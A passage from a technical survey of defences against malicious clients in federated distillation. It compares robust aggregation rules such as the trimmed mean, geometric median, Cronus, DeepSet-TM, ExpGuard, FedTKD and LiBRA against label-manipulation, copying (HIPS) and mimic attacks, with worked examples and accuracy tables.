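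Chang and colleagues compared Cronus with FedAVG when all clients were honest. Cronus was 1.5 points behind on MNIST, 3.7 on Purchase, 4.8 on SVHN and 8.3 on CIFAR-10. These gaps reflect both the filtering and the sharing of predictions instead of parameters. The effect of the filter can't be separated out without a version of Cronus that takes the plain average.

Dhasade and colleagues measured how much the rule alone reduces accuracy, though they studied servers that combine predictions when the models are used. With 17 honest clients, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (in per cent) was as follows.

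| Data split | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uneven | 77.9 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 65.0 |
| Middle | 80.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Least uneven | 81.4 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 77.6 |

As the data become more uneven, the accuracy lost by using the geometric median rises from 1.7 to 4.2 points, and that lost by using the coordinate-wise median rises from 3.8 to 12.9. This would be expected if only some clients have learned a class well. For example, if eight of 20 honest clients recognise a ship and give that class a probability of 0.9, while the other twelve have hardly seen one and give it 0.05, the plain mean for ship is 0.39 but the median is 0.05. No rule that uses only the predictions for a single input can distinguish eight knowledgeable clients from eight colluding ones.

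### When averaging-type rules are safe

Dhasade and colleagues work out when a robust rule is guaranteed to preserve the top class. Suppose f of N clients may replace their predictions for an input with anything valid. The margin here is the gap between the top two classes in the average that all N clients would produce if honest. Let σ be the largest standard deviation, over the classes, of the clients' honest probabilities. The trimmed mean then keeps the same top class whenever

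$$\text{margin} > 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N}{N-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{N-f}}\right)\sigma,\qquad \kappa=\frac{6f}{N-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{N-2f}\right)$$

The constant κ measures how far the attackers can move the trimmed mean from the honest clients' average, relative to how much the honest clients disagree. The first square root accounts for this error, and the second for the difference between the average of all N honest predictions and the average of the N − f that the attackers leave untouched. The attackers can then increase the error by at most the share of inputs that fail the condition. The rule is safe when honest clients agree closely or when the top class leads by a wide margin.

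For comparison, one attacker can change the gap between two classes in the plain mean by at most 2/N, so f attackers cannot change its top class when the margin exceeds 2f/N.

| Attackers | Trimmed mean is safe above | Plain mean is safe above | Trimmed mean has the better guarantee if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 17 | 1.8σ | 0.12 | σ < 0.064 |
| 4 of 17 | 5.6σ | 0.47 | σ < 0.084 |
| 9 of 20 | 34.7σ | 0.90 | σ < 0.026 |

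With nine attackers out of 20, the guarantee is useful only if the honest clients' probabilities differ by no more than two or three hundredths, which is rare except on easy images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the trimmed mean can do better in practice. Still, the calculation agrees with the experiments, in which robust rules lose much of their value as attackers approach half of the clients and the honest clients disagree.

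### An aggregator that learns from attacks

Instead of choosing a fixed formula, the server can train a small neural network to combine the predictions. Dhasade and colleagues use an architecture called DeepSet. One network, ρ, processes each client's prediction separately, the server averages the results, and a second network, μ, turns the average into class scores:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\mu\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\rho(z_i)\Big)$$

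The order of the clients makes no difference to the average, so training doesn't have to cover every ordering of the attackers. The server trains the network on simulated attacks:

1. Take a labelled example and collect the clients' honest predictions for it.
2. Pick up to f clients at random and replace their predictions with random valid vectors.
3. Adjust these vectors in 50 steps to increase the aggregator's loss.
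4. Repeat this for many random choices of clients and keep the most damaging case found.
5. Update the aggregator so that it gives the right answer in that case.

With 17 clients and up to four attackers, there are 3,213 possible groups of attackers, and each training step samples 300 of them. When the server uses the aggregator, it replaces the average inside the formula with a trimmed mean. Dhasade and colleagues call the result DeepSet-TM.

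The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 with the middle data split and four attackers out of 17. The runner-up attack is the white-box version of SIA, and the optimised attack searches numerically for the most damaging vectors.

| Rule | No attack | LMA | Runner-up attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 80.0 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.6 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 41.7 |
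| Geometric median | 77.0 | 75.4 | 59.6 | 39.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8 | 74.9 | 60.8 | 44.9 |
| DeepSet-TM | 79.6 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 49.6 |

The geometric median almost cancels the effect of LMA here, but it recovers less than four points against the runner-up attack and nothing against the optimised one. Rules that protect against implausible false classes therefore don't necessarily protect against plausible ones. Roux and colleagues did not run the runner-up attack, so their results may overstate how well the geometric median would work in training.

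Across the three datasets, DeepSet-TM beat the best fixed rule by 4.7 to 22.2 points when each rule faced the attack that hurt it most. Much of that lead came from the optimised attack, which closely resembles the one used in DeepSet-TM's training. Without it, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News. The larger leads still matter, because an attacker who can compute the optimised attack has every reason to use it, but they measure performance against an attack that the defender anticipated. Giving the attackers three times as many optimisation steps on AG-News did not lower accuracy.

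Trimming improves worst-case accuracy about as much as training with simulated attacks. On the most uneven CIFAR-100 split, the worst accuracy over five attacks, excluding the optimised one, was 30.8% for a plain DeepSet. Trimming alone raised it to 55.0%, simulated attacks alone raised it to 54.1%, and both together raised it to 56.7%. The simulated attacks increased training time on CIFAR-10 from about one minute to 86 minutes, while trimming needs no training.

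DeepSet-TM protects the answers that a group of models gives, not the training of a model on those answers. A server could in principle use it to label a public dataset, but Dhasade and colleagues did not test this. It would also need labelled examples, for which they set aside 10% of the training data, but federated distillation usually has only unlabelled public inputs.

### Small errors on every input

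All these rules treat each public input separately, so they can miss a small bias that a malicious client repeats across inputs. Suppose the honest clients' probabilities for the correct class have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each image, and a malicious client reports a probability 0.05 too low on every image. On one image, that is half a standard deviation, and a filter strict enough to remove the client would also remove most of the honest clients. Averaging over 10,000 images makes the bias much easier to detect. If honest deviations were independent from image to image, an honest client's average deviation would have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the malicious client's average deviation would be 50 times that. Real honest clients have consistent biases, especially with uneven data, so the gap would be smaller.

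Neither the geometric median nor Cronus computes such an average. Nine clients who shade their predictions in this way move the plain mean by only about 0.02, which matters mainly for inputs with a low margin. However, attackers can choose larger and better-aimed shifts while staying within the range of honest predictions. Under Cronus, a client whose predictions the server has discarded for 99,999 images still has a full vote on the next one. Roux and colleagues designed ExpGuard to use the evidence from all inputs and from earlier rounds.

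## Defences that score clients over many inputs and rounds

Several defences estimate how far to trust a client from all of its predictions in a round, and sometimes from those in earlier rounds.

### ExpGuard

ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, gives every client a weight and updates it in each round:

1. For each public input, the server computes a robust estimate, such as the geometric median, and measures how far each client's prediction is from it.
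2. It adds up each client's distances over the whole public dataset. The sum is the client's outlier score, s_i.
3. It multiplies the client's weight p_i by exp(−s_i).
4. It averages the predictions for each input with the new weights.

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\,e^{-s_i},\qquad \bar Y(x)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,Y_i(x)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose three honest clients and two attackers all start with weight 1 and receive these invented scores.

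| Client | Score, round 1 | Share of total weight | Score, round 2 | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.4 | 29.5% | 0.5 | 32.9% |
| Honest 2 | 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.4 | 32.9% |
| Honest 3 | 0.6 | 24.2% | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Attacker 1 | 1.5 | 9.8% | 1.6 | 3.6% |
| Attacker 2 | 1.5 | 9.8% | 1.6 | 3.6% |

For one photograph, the honest clients give cat, dog and ship probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attackers, who make up 40% of the clients, give ship probability 1. A plain average gives ship 0.46 and cat 0.42. With ExpGuard's weights, cat leads ship by 0.56 to 0.28 in the first round and by 0.65 to 0.17 in the second. By then the attackers hold only 7% of the weight, so the largest honest margin they can overturn is 0.08, compared with 0.67 under a plain average.

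Attackers who behave honestly at first keep their weight until they attack, but they gain none over honest clients, who keep theirs too. If the two attackers waited until the last round, they would still hold about 20% of the weight in that round, and the final model in FedDistill learns only from the last round's labels. The attacks Roux and colleagues tested follow the same rule in every round, so their results don't cover delayed attacks.

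### Why the filter version works better

The best version, ExpGuard+Filter, uses the direction of greatest variation, as Cronus does, but does not discard any clients. A client's score is its distance from the mean along that direction, added up over all inputs.

The two-class image on which Cronus failed shows why scoring clients over many images helps. Four honest clients were farther from the mean than the nine attackers, but the eleven honest clients' average distance was only 0.34. If different honest clients are overconfident on different images, each one's distance averages about 0.34 over many images, compared with 0.40 for every attacker.

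Nine attackers out of 20 clients move the mean prediction 45% of the way from the honest predictions to their own. Honest clients are then about 0.45 of that distance from the mean, and attackers about 0.55. This difference is small on one image but consistent over thousands.

ExpGuard's effect depends heavily on whether the server averages or sums the distances over the images. If it averaged them, a difference of 0.06 would reduce the attackers' share of the weight only from 45% to 30% in ten rounds. If it sums them over 100,000 images, the attackers lose practically all their weight at once, but so does an honest client whose average distance is just 0.001 larger than another's, because e⁻¹⁰⁰ is almost zero. Roux and colleagues say that needing no tuning is an advantage of ExpGuard. Their published algorithm has no rescaling step, but a sensible implementation seems to need one.

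With nine attackers out of 20, ExpGuard+Filter reached the following test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | All clients honest, plain mean | Random labels | LMA | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 63.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Clothing1M | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 68.5 |

With client scoring, CPA lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 by only one point, compared with nine under the geometric median. The geometric median was slightly better against random labels on that dataset. CIFAR-100 remained the hardest case, with LMA lowering accuracy by almost ten points under client scoring and more than 15 under the geometric median. Scoring the clients took 0.08 seconds per round for 100,000 images with ten classes, and 3.2 seconds for 60,000 images with 100 classes. These results apply to attackers that do not try to disguise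 their votes.

Roux and colleagues also claim that ExpGuard significantly improves every aggregation rule, but their comparison supports this only for the filter version. On CINIC-10 under CPA, adding ExpGuard changed accuracy from 45.9% to 45.8% for the plain mean, from 71.2% to 71.9% for the geometric median, and from 65.9% to 66.1% for Cronus. On CIFAR-10 under CPA, accuracy with ExpGuard fell to 10.7% for the geometric median, with a standard deviation of 18.2, and to 2.3% for Cronus.

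An accuracy of 2.3% is far below the level of guessing, so that model must have learned systematically wrong labels. This probably happened because the attackers shifted the robust estimate toward their own predictions, which made the honest clients the outliers, and the exponential update then reduced the honest clients' weight. If the scores in the example are reversed, to 1.5 for the honest clients and 0.5 for the attackers in both rounds, the attackers end up with 83% of the weight. ExpGuard therefore amplifies errors in the underlying score as well as correct judgments.

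Full distance from the mean can also be a misleading score, because it includes honest clients' disagreement in every direction. When 45% of clients are attackers, honest clients are farther from the mean than attackers once the honest clients' spread exceeds about a third of the gap between the two groups. The filter version ignores most of that spread, which may be why it is the only version that succeeds.

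### Comparing clients class by class

Chen and colleagues designed FedTKD to avoid a cold start. Earlier detectors that worked on logits had to collect examples of malicious logits and train a classifier on them before they could catch anyone. FedTKD instead compares clients within each round:

1. The server trains its own model on the public dataset.
2. It groups each client's logits by class and joins those for one class into a single long vector.
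3. For each class, it computes the cosine similarity between the client's vector and that of the server's model. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.
4. It uses these similarities, ten per client for ten classes, to sort the clients into two clusters with k-means.
5. It checks how accurate each cluster's logits are on the public dataset and trusts the more accurate cluster.

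SecondMax, which raises several wrong classes almost to the level of the top one, is easy to detect this way. If every photograph of a class produced the ten honest logits from the earlier example, a SecondMax client would have a cosine similarity of about 0.62 with an honest client, while a client that randomly swapped the top score on half of the photographs would have 0.72. Chen and colleagues report that the clusters separated the attackers from the first round in both attacks. Clients trained on noisy data were harder to find, and correct clustering took up to six rounds. Under attack, FedTKD was more accurate than the five methods compared with it on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though not in every test on MNIST.

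The final step needs a labelled public dataset, which federated distillation usually lacks. The labels are also why FedTKD could work with about half of the clients malicious, when a rule that trusts the larger group would have had no majority to rely on. But a server with labels could measure each client's accuracy without any clustering. The server should take this measurement itself. Dhasade and colleagues mention FedMDR, a 2021 method that weights clients by the accuracy they report, but a malicious client could report any number.

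Yu and colleagues proposed a distance-based defence alongside their shuffle-and-scale attack, which permutes a logit vector and multiplies it by a factor. It needs no accuracy check, but it does need to know which public inputs belong to which class:

1. The server averages each client's logits over all public inputs of a class.
2. For each class, it groups these averages by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups of similar points, and takes the largest cluster as honest.
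3. It averages the largest cluster to estimate the honest logits.
4. It computes each client's cosine similarity to this estimate and turns the similarities into weights with a softmax.
5. It averages each client's weights over the classes and uses the result to combine the logits.

Yu and colleagues tested this defence on MNIST, divided equally among the clients, 30% of whom were attackers. They used their own attack, label flipping and the addition of a large vector. Under all three, accuracy in FedMD, DS-FL and FedDF stayed close to its level without attackers.

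Their security argument is weaker than these results. They argue that a more effective attack moves the cosine towards −1 and the attacker's weight towards zero. But a cosine of −1 means reversing every sign, which they reject elsewhere in the paper as a poor attack. The shuffled cat vector, their own earlier example of an attack, has a cosine of −0.05 with the honest vector.

At a softmax temperature of 1, three such attackers among ten clients would together keep 13% of the weight. A temperature of 0.1 would reduce this to almost nothing, so the result depends on the temperature the server chooses. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so at temperature 1 the attackers could multiply their logits by about seven and contribute as much to the weighted sum as the honest clients, without changing their scores.

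Averaging over a class also hides errors on a few inputs. If a client sends (0, 2, 4) instead of (4, 2, 0) for 5% of the cat pictures, its class average becomes (3.8, 2, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the honest vector. An attacker that targets only a few inputs could therefore keep its full weight.

Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a more recent defence in *Defending Against Malicious Clients in Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. According to the abstract, it aligns the models' outputs on public data and redistributes how much each client contributes to mutual learning. They claim that it eliminates the effect of malicious data and preserves honest clients' accuracy, including when their data and models differ. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't specify the attacks or the fraction of attackers, so it is weak evidence for these claims.

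### Selecting clients by a logit fingerprint

Logits can also identify attackers in ordinary federated learning, where clients share parameters. Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects the client whose parameters lie closest to those of its neighbours. Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, keep Krum's selection rule but replace the parameters it compares with a small table of logits:

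1. Each client trains the global model on its private data.
2. It generates ten random inputs for each class and adjusts them by gradient descent until its own model gives that class the highest logit it can.
3. It runs the adjusted inputs through its model and averages the ten logit vectors for each class. With C classes this gives a C × C table, the client's fingerprint.
4. It sends the fingerprint and its parameters to the server.
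5. The server scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest fingerprints, where n is the number of clients in the round and f the number of attackers it expects.
6. It selects the clients with the lowest scores and combines their parameters as usual.

With ten clients and two expected attackers, a client's score covers its six nearest neighbours. The fingerprint for ten classes has 100 numbers, or 400 bytes, while the largest network in the experiments has 4.9 million parameters. To produce it, clients must adjust the random inputs, which takes between 78% and 217% as much work as a round of local training.

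Tijani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against backdoors and manipulated labels. Each round had two attackers among ten clients, or among twelve for Bulyan, a rule that adds a second filter to Krum's selection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in eleven settings. The fingerprint versions of Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several selected clients) and Bulyan kept its success rate below 40% in all eleven. Under a backdoor attack, the fingerprints ranked malicious clients above honest ones almost as reliably as full parameter vectors did. The probability that a random attacker looked more suspicious than a random honest client was at least 0.988 for both methods, and differed between them by at most 0.006.

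These results show that a small table of logits is enough to find attackers who report it truthfully. Tijani and colleagues left forged fingerprints to future work, but forging one looks easy. A malicious client could train a second model honestly and send that model's fingerprint with poisoned parameters. LiBRA selects clients without reading their parameters, so its selection step would not detect the mismatch.

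Tijani and colleagues also point out that an attacker might not need to forge anything. In the largest network, small parameter changes in more than four million independent directions leave the 100 fingerprint values unchanged, to a first approximation.

LiBRA still averages parameters, so an attacker that passes the selection can exploit the unbounded average. This kind of forgery is harder in federated distillation because the server scores the same predictions that it trains on. A malicious client can get a good score on an input only by sending a plausible prediction for it.

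Tijani and colleagues also prove when the selection works. Suppose all honest fingerprints lie within a distance D of one another, and every attacker's fingerprint lies at least (1+γ)D from every honest one. If the server selects a single client, it will be honest whenever

$$(1+\gamma)^2 > \frac{n-f-2}{n-2f-1}$$

For ten clients and two attackers, γ has to exceed about 0.10, so the attackers must be more than about 10% farther from the honest clients than the honest clients are from one another. This condition is easy to satisfy when honest clients agree closely, but may be impossible when they don't.

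### When an honest client is the outlier

Each of these defences treats disagreement with other clients, or with the server's model, as a sign of dishonesty. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains why this fails for parameter updates. Guarantees usually assume that honest updates cluster tightly, but an honest client that has seen only some of the classes produces a different update. Its predictions also differ from those of other clients.

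Suppose five honest clients share ten public pictures, two of which show ships. Only client E has trained on ships. For each ship picture, it predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) for cat, dog and ship, while the other four predict (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). All five agree on the remaining eight pictures. The geometric median of the ship predictions is the same as the other four clients' prediction, so their scores are 0. Client E's prediction is 1.06 away from the median on each ship picture, giving it a total score of 2.11.

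| | Client E's share of the weight | Averaged probability of ship on ship pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20% | 0.220 |
| ExpGuard, round 1 | 2.9% | 0.075 |
| ExpGuard, round 2 | 0.4% | 0.053 |

The plain average also labels the pictures "cat", but its ship probability of 0.22 still lets a student learn that they are unusual cats. ExpGuard removes almost all of that information in two rounds. An attacker who falsely gave ship probability 1 on two cat pictures would be 1.18 away from the other clients on each, so the server would have little reason to treat the two clients differently.

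Scoring clients over more inputs and rounds averages out random errors but doesn't solve this problem, because client E differs from the others systematically. Each additional ship picture therefore counts as further evidence against it.

The other defences also mishandle this client. FedTKD would probably put E in one cluster and the other clients in a second. If E also recognised cats and dogs, its cluster would be more accurate on the labelled pictures, and the server would discard four honest clients. If E recognised only ships, the server would discard E.

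Yu and colleagues' defence would penalise E less. It would lower E's weight for the ship class but then average E's weights over all classes, so with ten classes E would keep most of its influence. An attacker that falsified only one class would keep most of its influence for the same reason.

If the server kept a separate weight for each class, it could penalise that attacker more accurately, but it would also ignore E on the one class that only E knows. With a few labelled ship pictures, the server could check which clients classify ships correctly.

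### Attack tests on uneven data

Most evaluations avoid this difficulty by giving every client a similar mixture of data.

| Defence | Attackers in the tests | Data during attacks | What the server combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard (Roux and colleagues) | 9 of 20 | i.i.d. | Predictions |
| FedTKD (Chen and colleagues) | About half | i.i.d. | Logits |
| Distance-based weights (Yu and colleagues) | 30% | MNIST, divided equally | Logits |
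| LiBRA (Tijani and colleagues) | 2 of 10 or 12 per round | i.i.d. | Parameters |
| Robust rules and DeepSet-TM (Dhasade and colleagues) | 3 of 10, 4 of 17, 5 of 25 | Uneven | Predictions, with no training on the result |

Chen and colleagues tested FedTKD on uneven data, but in separate experiments without attackers. *FedRAD* (2021) is an exception among methods that use distillation. Its tests include clients that train on flipped labels, as well as data with uneven class mixtures and uneven amounts per client. However, its clients send parameters as well as predictions. According to Roux and colleagues, it weights each client by how closely its predictions match the majority's, which would also lower client E's weight.

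Dhasade and colleagues provide the closest evidence for predictions. They applied LMA to 10, 17 and 25 clients with strongly uneven shares of CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers | Plain mean | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 42.5 | 52.4 | 45.2 | 62.6 |
| 4 of 17 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| 5 of 25 | 59.7 | 52.1 | 70.1 | 70.7 |

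The geometric median gained 11 to 20 points over the plain mean, so a defence can still help when data is uneven. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the plain mean with 17 and 25 clients, because ignoring honest predictions did more harm than its protection did good.

These rules treat each input separately, so the experiment doesn't show how ExpGuard's accumulated scores would behave. It also used at most 30% attackers and pre-trained models, whose predictions probably agree more than those of models trained from scratch.

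Results for shared parameters are more discouraging. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested robust rules on uneven CIFAR-10 data with three malicious clients out of ten. Under the attack that hurt each rule most, the established rules often reached only about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The paper was promoting its own rule, which did better, and parameters are easier to attack than predictions, so the figures don't apply directly to distillation. They do show that a rule that does well on i.i.d. data can fail on uneven data.

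### What theory says about differing data

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, ask how much a client should rely on others when some are malicious and the honest ones have different data. In their simplest model, each honest client i wants to estimate its own mean μ_i from m samples with variance σ². It gives weight 1−λ to the average of its own samples and weight λ to a robust aggregate of all n clients' averages, f of which may be false. The λ that minimises their bound on the error is

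$$\lambda^*=\frac{v}{(1+\kappa)\,v+\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2+\kappa\Delta^2},\qquad v=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here v is roughly the error the client would make on its own, and μ̄ is the average of the honest clients' means. Δ² is the average squared distance between those means and μ̄, so it measures how much honest clients differ. The constant κ has the same meaning as in the trimmed-mean guarantee and is 0 when there are no attackers.

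The term ‖μ_i − μ̄‖² is the error from learning from clients with different data, even if they are all honest. Attackers add κΔ², which is zero when honest clients have identical means. Attackers can avoid detection only by staying within the range of the honest clients' disagreement, so the damage grows with both the number of attackers and the unevenness of the data. Collecting more samples reduces v but neither of these terms.

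The next table applies the formula to one of their simulations, with σ = 15 and m = 20. The value κ = 0.2 under attack is an assumption for illustration.

| Standard deviation of the honest clients' means | Best λ, no attackers | Best λ, with attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

In simulations by Allouah and colleagues with 150 attackers among 600 clients, choosing the right λ halved the error compared with a client that used only its own data. Full collaboration (λ = 1) can be worse than learning alone, and they extend this conclusion to binary classification under stricter assumptions about the loss.

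The mean-estimation result comes from work that did not study federated distillation, but it holds for any vectors, including predictions. In methods such as FedMD, where the clients are the students, a client with unusual data can give less weight to the combined predictions and more to its own labelled examples. The server in FedDistill has no private data to use in this way.

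## Impersonating honest clients

The defences described so far compare each client's predictions with those of the others. A malicious client can pass this comparison by copying an honest client's prediction, or it can send its own predictions under an honest client's name. This section calls both "impersonation". No paper on federated distillation appears to define an attack by that name, though work on parameter sharing uses the word for stolen identities.

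### Copying the most harmful honest prediction

Roux and colleagues propose a method of copying called Hiding In Plain Sight (HIPS). For each public input x, the attackers restrict themselves to the set

$$\mathcal A(x)=\operatorname{conv}\{Y_i(x): i\in\mathcal H\}$$

where 𝓗 is the set of honest clients and conv denotes the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of their predictions. Inside this set the attackers pursue the same aim as before. With LMA they maximise the loss between the combined label and the honest average, and with CPA they favour classes unlike the honest clients' top class.

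One of the honest predictions is always an optimal choice for the attackers, for the same reason that undisguised attackers do best by all voting for a single class. LMA's loss is convex in the vote y, and CPA's measure of similarity to the top class i, yᵀC_i, is linear in y, so a corner of the permitted set is always optimal. Here that set is the convex hull of the honest predictions, so its corners are honest predictions. The attackers evaluate each honest prediction and all send the most damaging one. They repeat this for every input, so they may copy different clients on different inputs.

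Suppose four honest clients and three attackers (α = 3/7) share a cat picture. The honest clients' average prediction for cat, dog and ship is (0.65, 0.20, 0.15). The table shows the result if all three attackers copy a given client. The CPA column uses the similarity matrix from the earlier three-image example.

| Copied client | Its prediction | Loss of the label (LMA wants it high) | Similarity to cat (CPA wants it low) |
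|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| B | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.894 | 0.036 |
| C | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.919 | 0.025 |
| D | (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.903 | 0.024 |

LMA copies C and CPA copies D. The loss is 0.886 without an attack. Copying C adds 0.032, while an undisguised LMA vote for ship would add 0.291, about nine times as much. The averaged label stays "cat" whether the attacker copies C or D, because every honest client ranks cat first, and so does every weighted average of their predictions.

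HIPS can change the top class only where some honest client gets it wrong. On a second picture, A, B and C predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but D predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The honest average is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). Both attacks copy D, so the label becomes (0.329, 0.557, 0.114) and its top class is "dog".

Under plain averaging, if the copied client puts the false class ahead of the true one by r, the attackers overturn the label when the honest margin is below r·α/(1−α). An undisguised vote has r = 1. In the second picture, r is 0.7 and the limit is 0.525, well above the honest margin of 0.125.

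### Why copies are hard to filter out

If nine of 20 clients are attackers and all copy one honest client, ten of the 20 predictions are identical. The geometric median then returns the copied prediction on every input. Each prediction pulls on the median with the same strength, so the ten others can at most match the ten copies, and only if they all pull in one direction. In the example above, the copies make up four of seven predictions, so the geometric median for the second picture is D's own prediction, which gives dog 0.8. The robust rule therefore produces a worse label than the plain average, which gave dog only 0.557.

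Cronus has a similar difficulty. Copied predictions form the same kind of tight cluster as undisguised votes, so Cronus's filter can again remove honest clients instead of attackers.

Copying also weakens ExpGuard+Filter, which scores clients by their distance from the mean along the direction of greatest variation. If ten of 20 predictions coincide, the mean lies halfway between them and the average of the other ten, so the other ten are on average at least as far from the mean as the copies. This holds for every input, so in the first round, when all clients have equal weight, the attackers' total scores can't exceed the honest clients' average. Without copying, the attackers were slightly farther from the mean than the honest clients, and ExpGuard+Filter relied on that difference.

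This argument requires a large group of attackers. With four attackers out of 20 clients, only five predictions coincide, the attackers' and the one they copy. These five lie three quarters of the gap between the two groups away from the mean of all 20, while the other 15 can be as little as one quarter away on average. Each attacker gives the worst prediction on every input, whereas a real client does so only on some, so an attacker's total over all inputs would stand out. Roux and colleagues tested HIPS only with nine attackers out of 20.

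### Accuracy under HIPS

The table shows the final accuracy under ExpGuard+Filter, in per cent.

| Data | No attack | LMA | HIPS+LMA | CPA | HIPS+CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Clothing1M | 69.0 | 68.3 | unclear | 68.5 | 57.7 |

HIPS made both attacks more damaging on every dataset with a usable figure. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss from CPA grew from under five points to more than 20. The HIPS+LMA figures for Clothing1M are the duplicates of the CPA row mentioned earlier. They probably belong to CPA, because otherwise the disguised attack would have cut accuracy under plain averaging to 33.7%, when LMA without a disguise left it at 40.3%.

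The attack may have done the most damage on CIFAR-100 because honest clients make more mistakes there. The dataset has 100 classes, and only about two thirds of its test images are classified correctly even without an attack. At least one of the eleven honest clients is therefore likely to be wrong on most inputs, and the attackers need only one such client to impersonate.

For CINIC-10, a fuller comparison covers ExpGuard combined with four ways of scoring the clients.

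| Attack | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA | 53.0 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| HIPS+LMA | 75.1 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 73.3 |
| CPA | 45.8 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 79.2 |
| HIPS+CPA | 72.7 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

With the plain mean, HIPS leaves the defender 22 to 27 points better off than the undisguised attack does. The mean has no filter to evade, so the disguise doesn't help the attackers, and it prevents them from casting the extreme votes that do the most harm. An undisguised attacker can also cast any vote inside the hull, so for a single label the restricted attack can never increase the loss more than the full one.

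With the geometric median, HIPS lowered accuracy by about six points, as one would expect if the server ends up scoring every client against the copied prediction. With Cronus, HIPS+CPA was no more damaging than CPA, within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 without ExpGuard, HIPS+CPA was slightly weaker than CPA. Accuracy was 79.4% under HIPS+CPA and 78.4% under CPA with the geometric median, and 77.3% and 74.5% with Cronus. The claim by Roux and colleagues that HIPS strengthens the attacks against all three defences is therefore too general, though it holds for ExpGuard+Filter.

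Roux and colleagues report that plain averaging is slightly more resilient than ExpGuard+Filter to HIPS but far less resilient to undisguised attacks. On Clothing1M under HIPS+CPA, plain averaging reached 63.4% and ExpGuard+Filter 57.7%. The server has to choose a rule before the attack is known, so they recommend the rule that loses least under the attack most effective against it.

By that standard ExpGuard+Filter does best on CINIC-10, with a worst result of 72.9%, against 66.2%, 65.7% and 45.8% for the other three scores. On CIFAR-100 its advantage is small. Its worst result there is 46.4%, under HIPS+CPA, while the plain mean's is 41.8%, under LMA, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. These are the worst cases only among the attacks tested. An attacker could use the same copying trick to promote the runner-up class, and nobody yet knows how accurate a defended system would remain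 under that attack.

### The mimic attack, which copies one client throughout

Before HIPS, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) introduced the mimic attack for clients that share gradients or parameters. The attackers pick one honest client and all send exactly what it sends. A filter can't remove the attackers without also removing the honest client, and their copies give that client's data too much influence. With eleven honest clients and nine mimics, the copied client's share of the average rises from 9% to 50%.

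The harm depends on whom the attackers copy. In *FedSECA* (2024), the attackers use a warm-up period to find the direction in which honest gradients vary most, then choose the client farthest along it and copy that client for the rest of training. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a variant in which the attackers copy the honest outlier with the most other honest updates around it, so that more extreme honest clients hide the copies. In its experiments on uneven data, this variant was often the most damaging of five attacks against several defences.

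A mimic would copy the same client's predictions on every public input. This attack is weaker than HIPS on each input but harder to detect over many. If each of eleven honest models misclassifies 15% of the public pictures, a mimic sends a wrong answer on 15% of them. A HIPS attacker can send one whenever at least one of the eleven models is wrong, which would be 83% of the pictures if the errors were independent. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so the true figure lies between 15% and 83%.

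A mimic's predictions match an honest client's exactly, on every input and in every round, so a defence that accumulates scores gives both the same score. If the data are i.i.d., the server then learns mainly from one ordinary client and loses part of the benefit of collaboration. If the data are uneven, attackers who copy a client with no images of ships can outweigh the only client that has them.

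### Getting honest predictions in time

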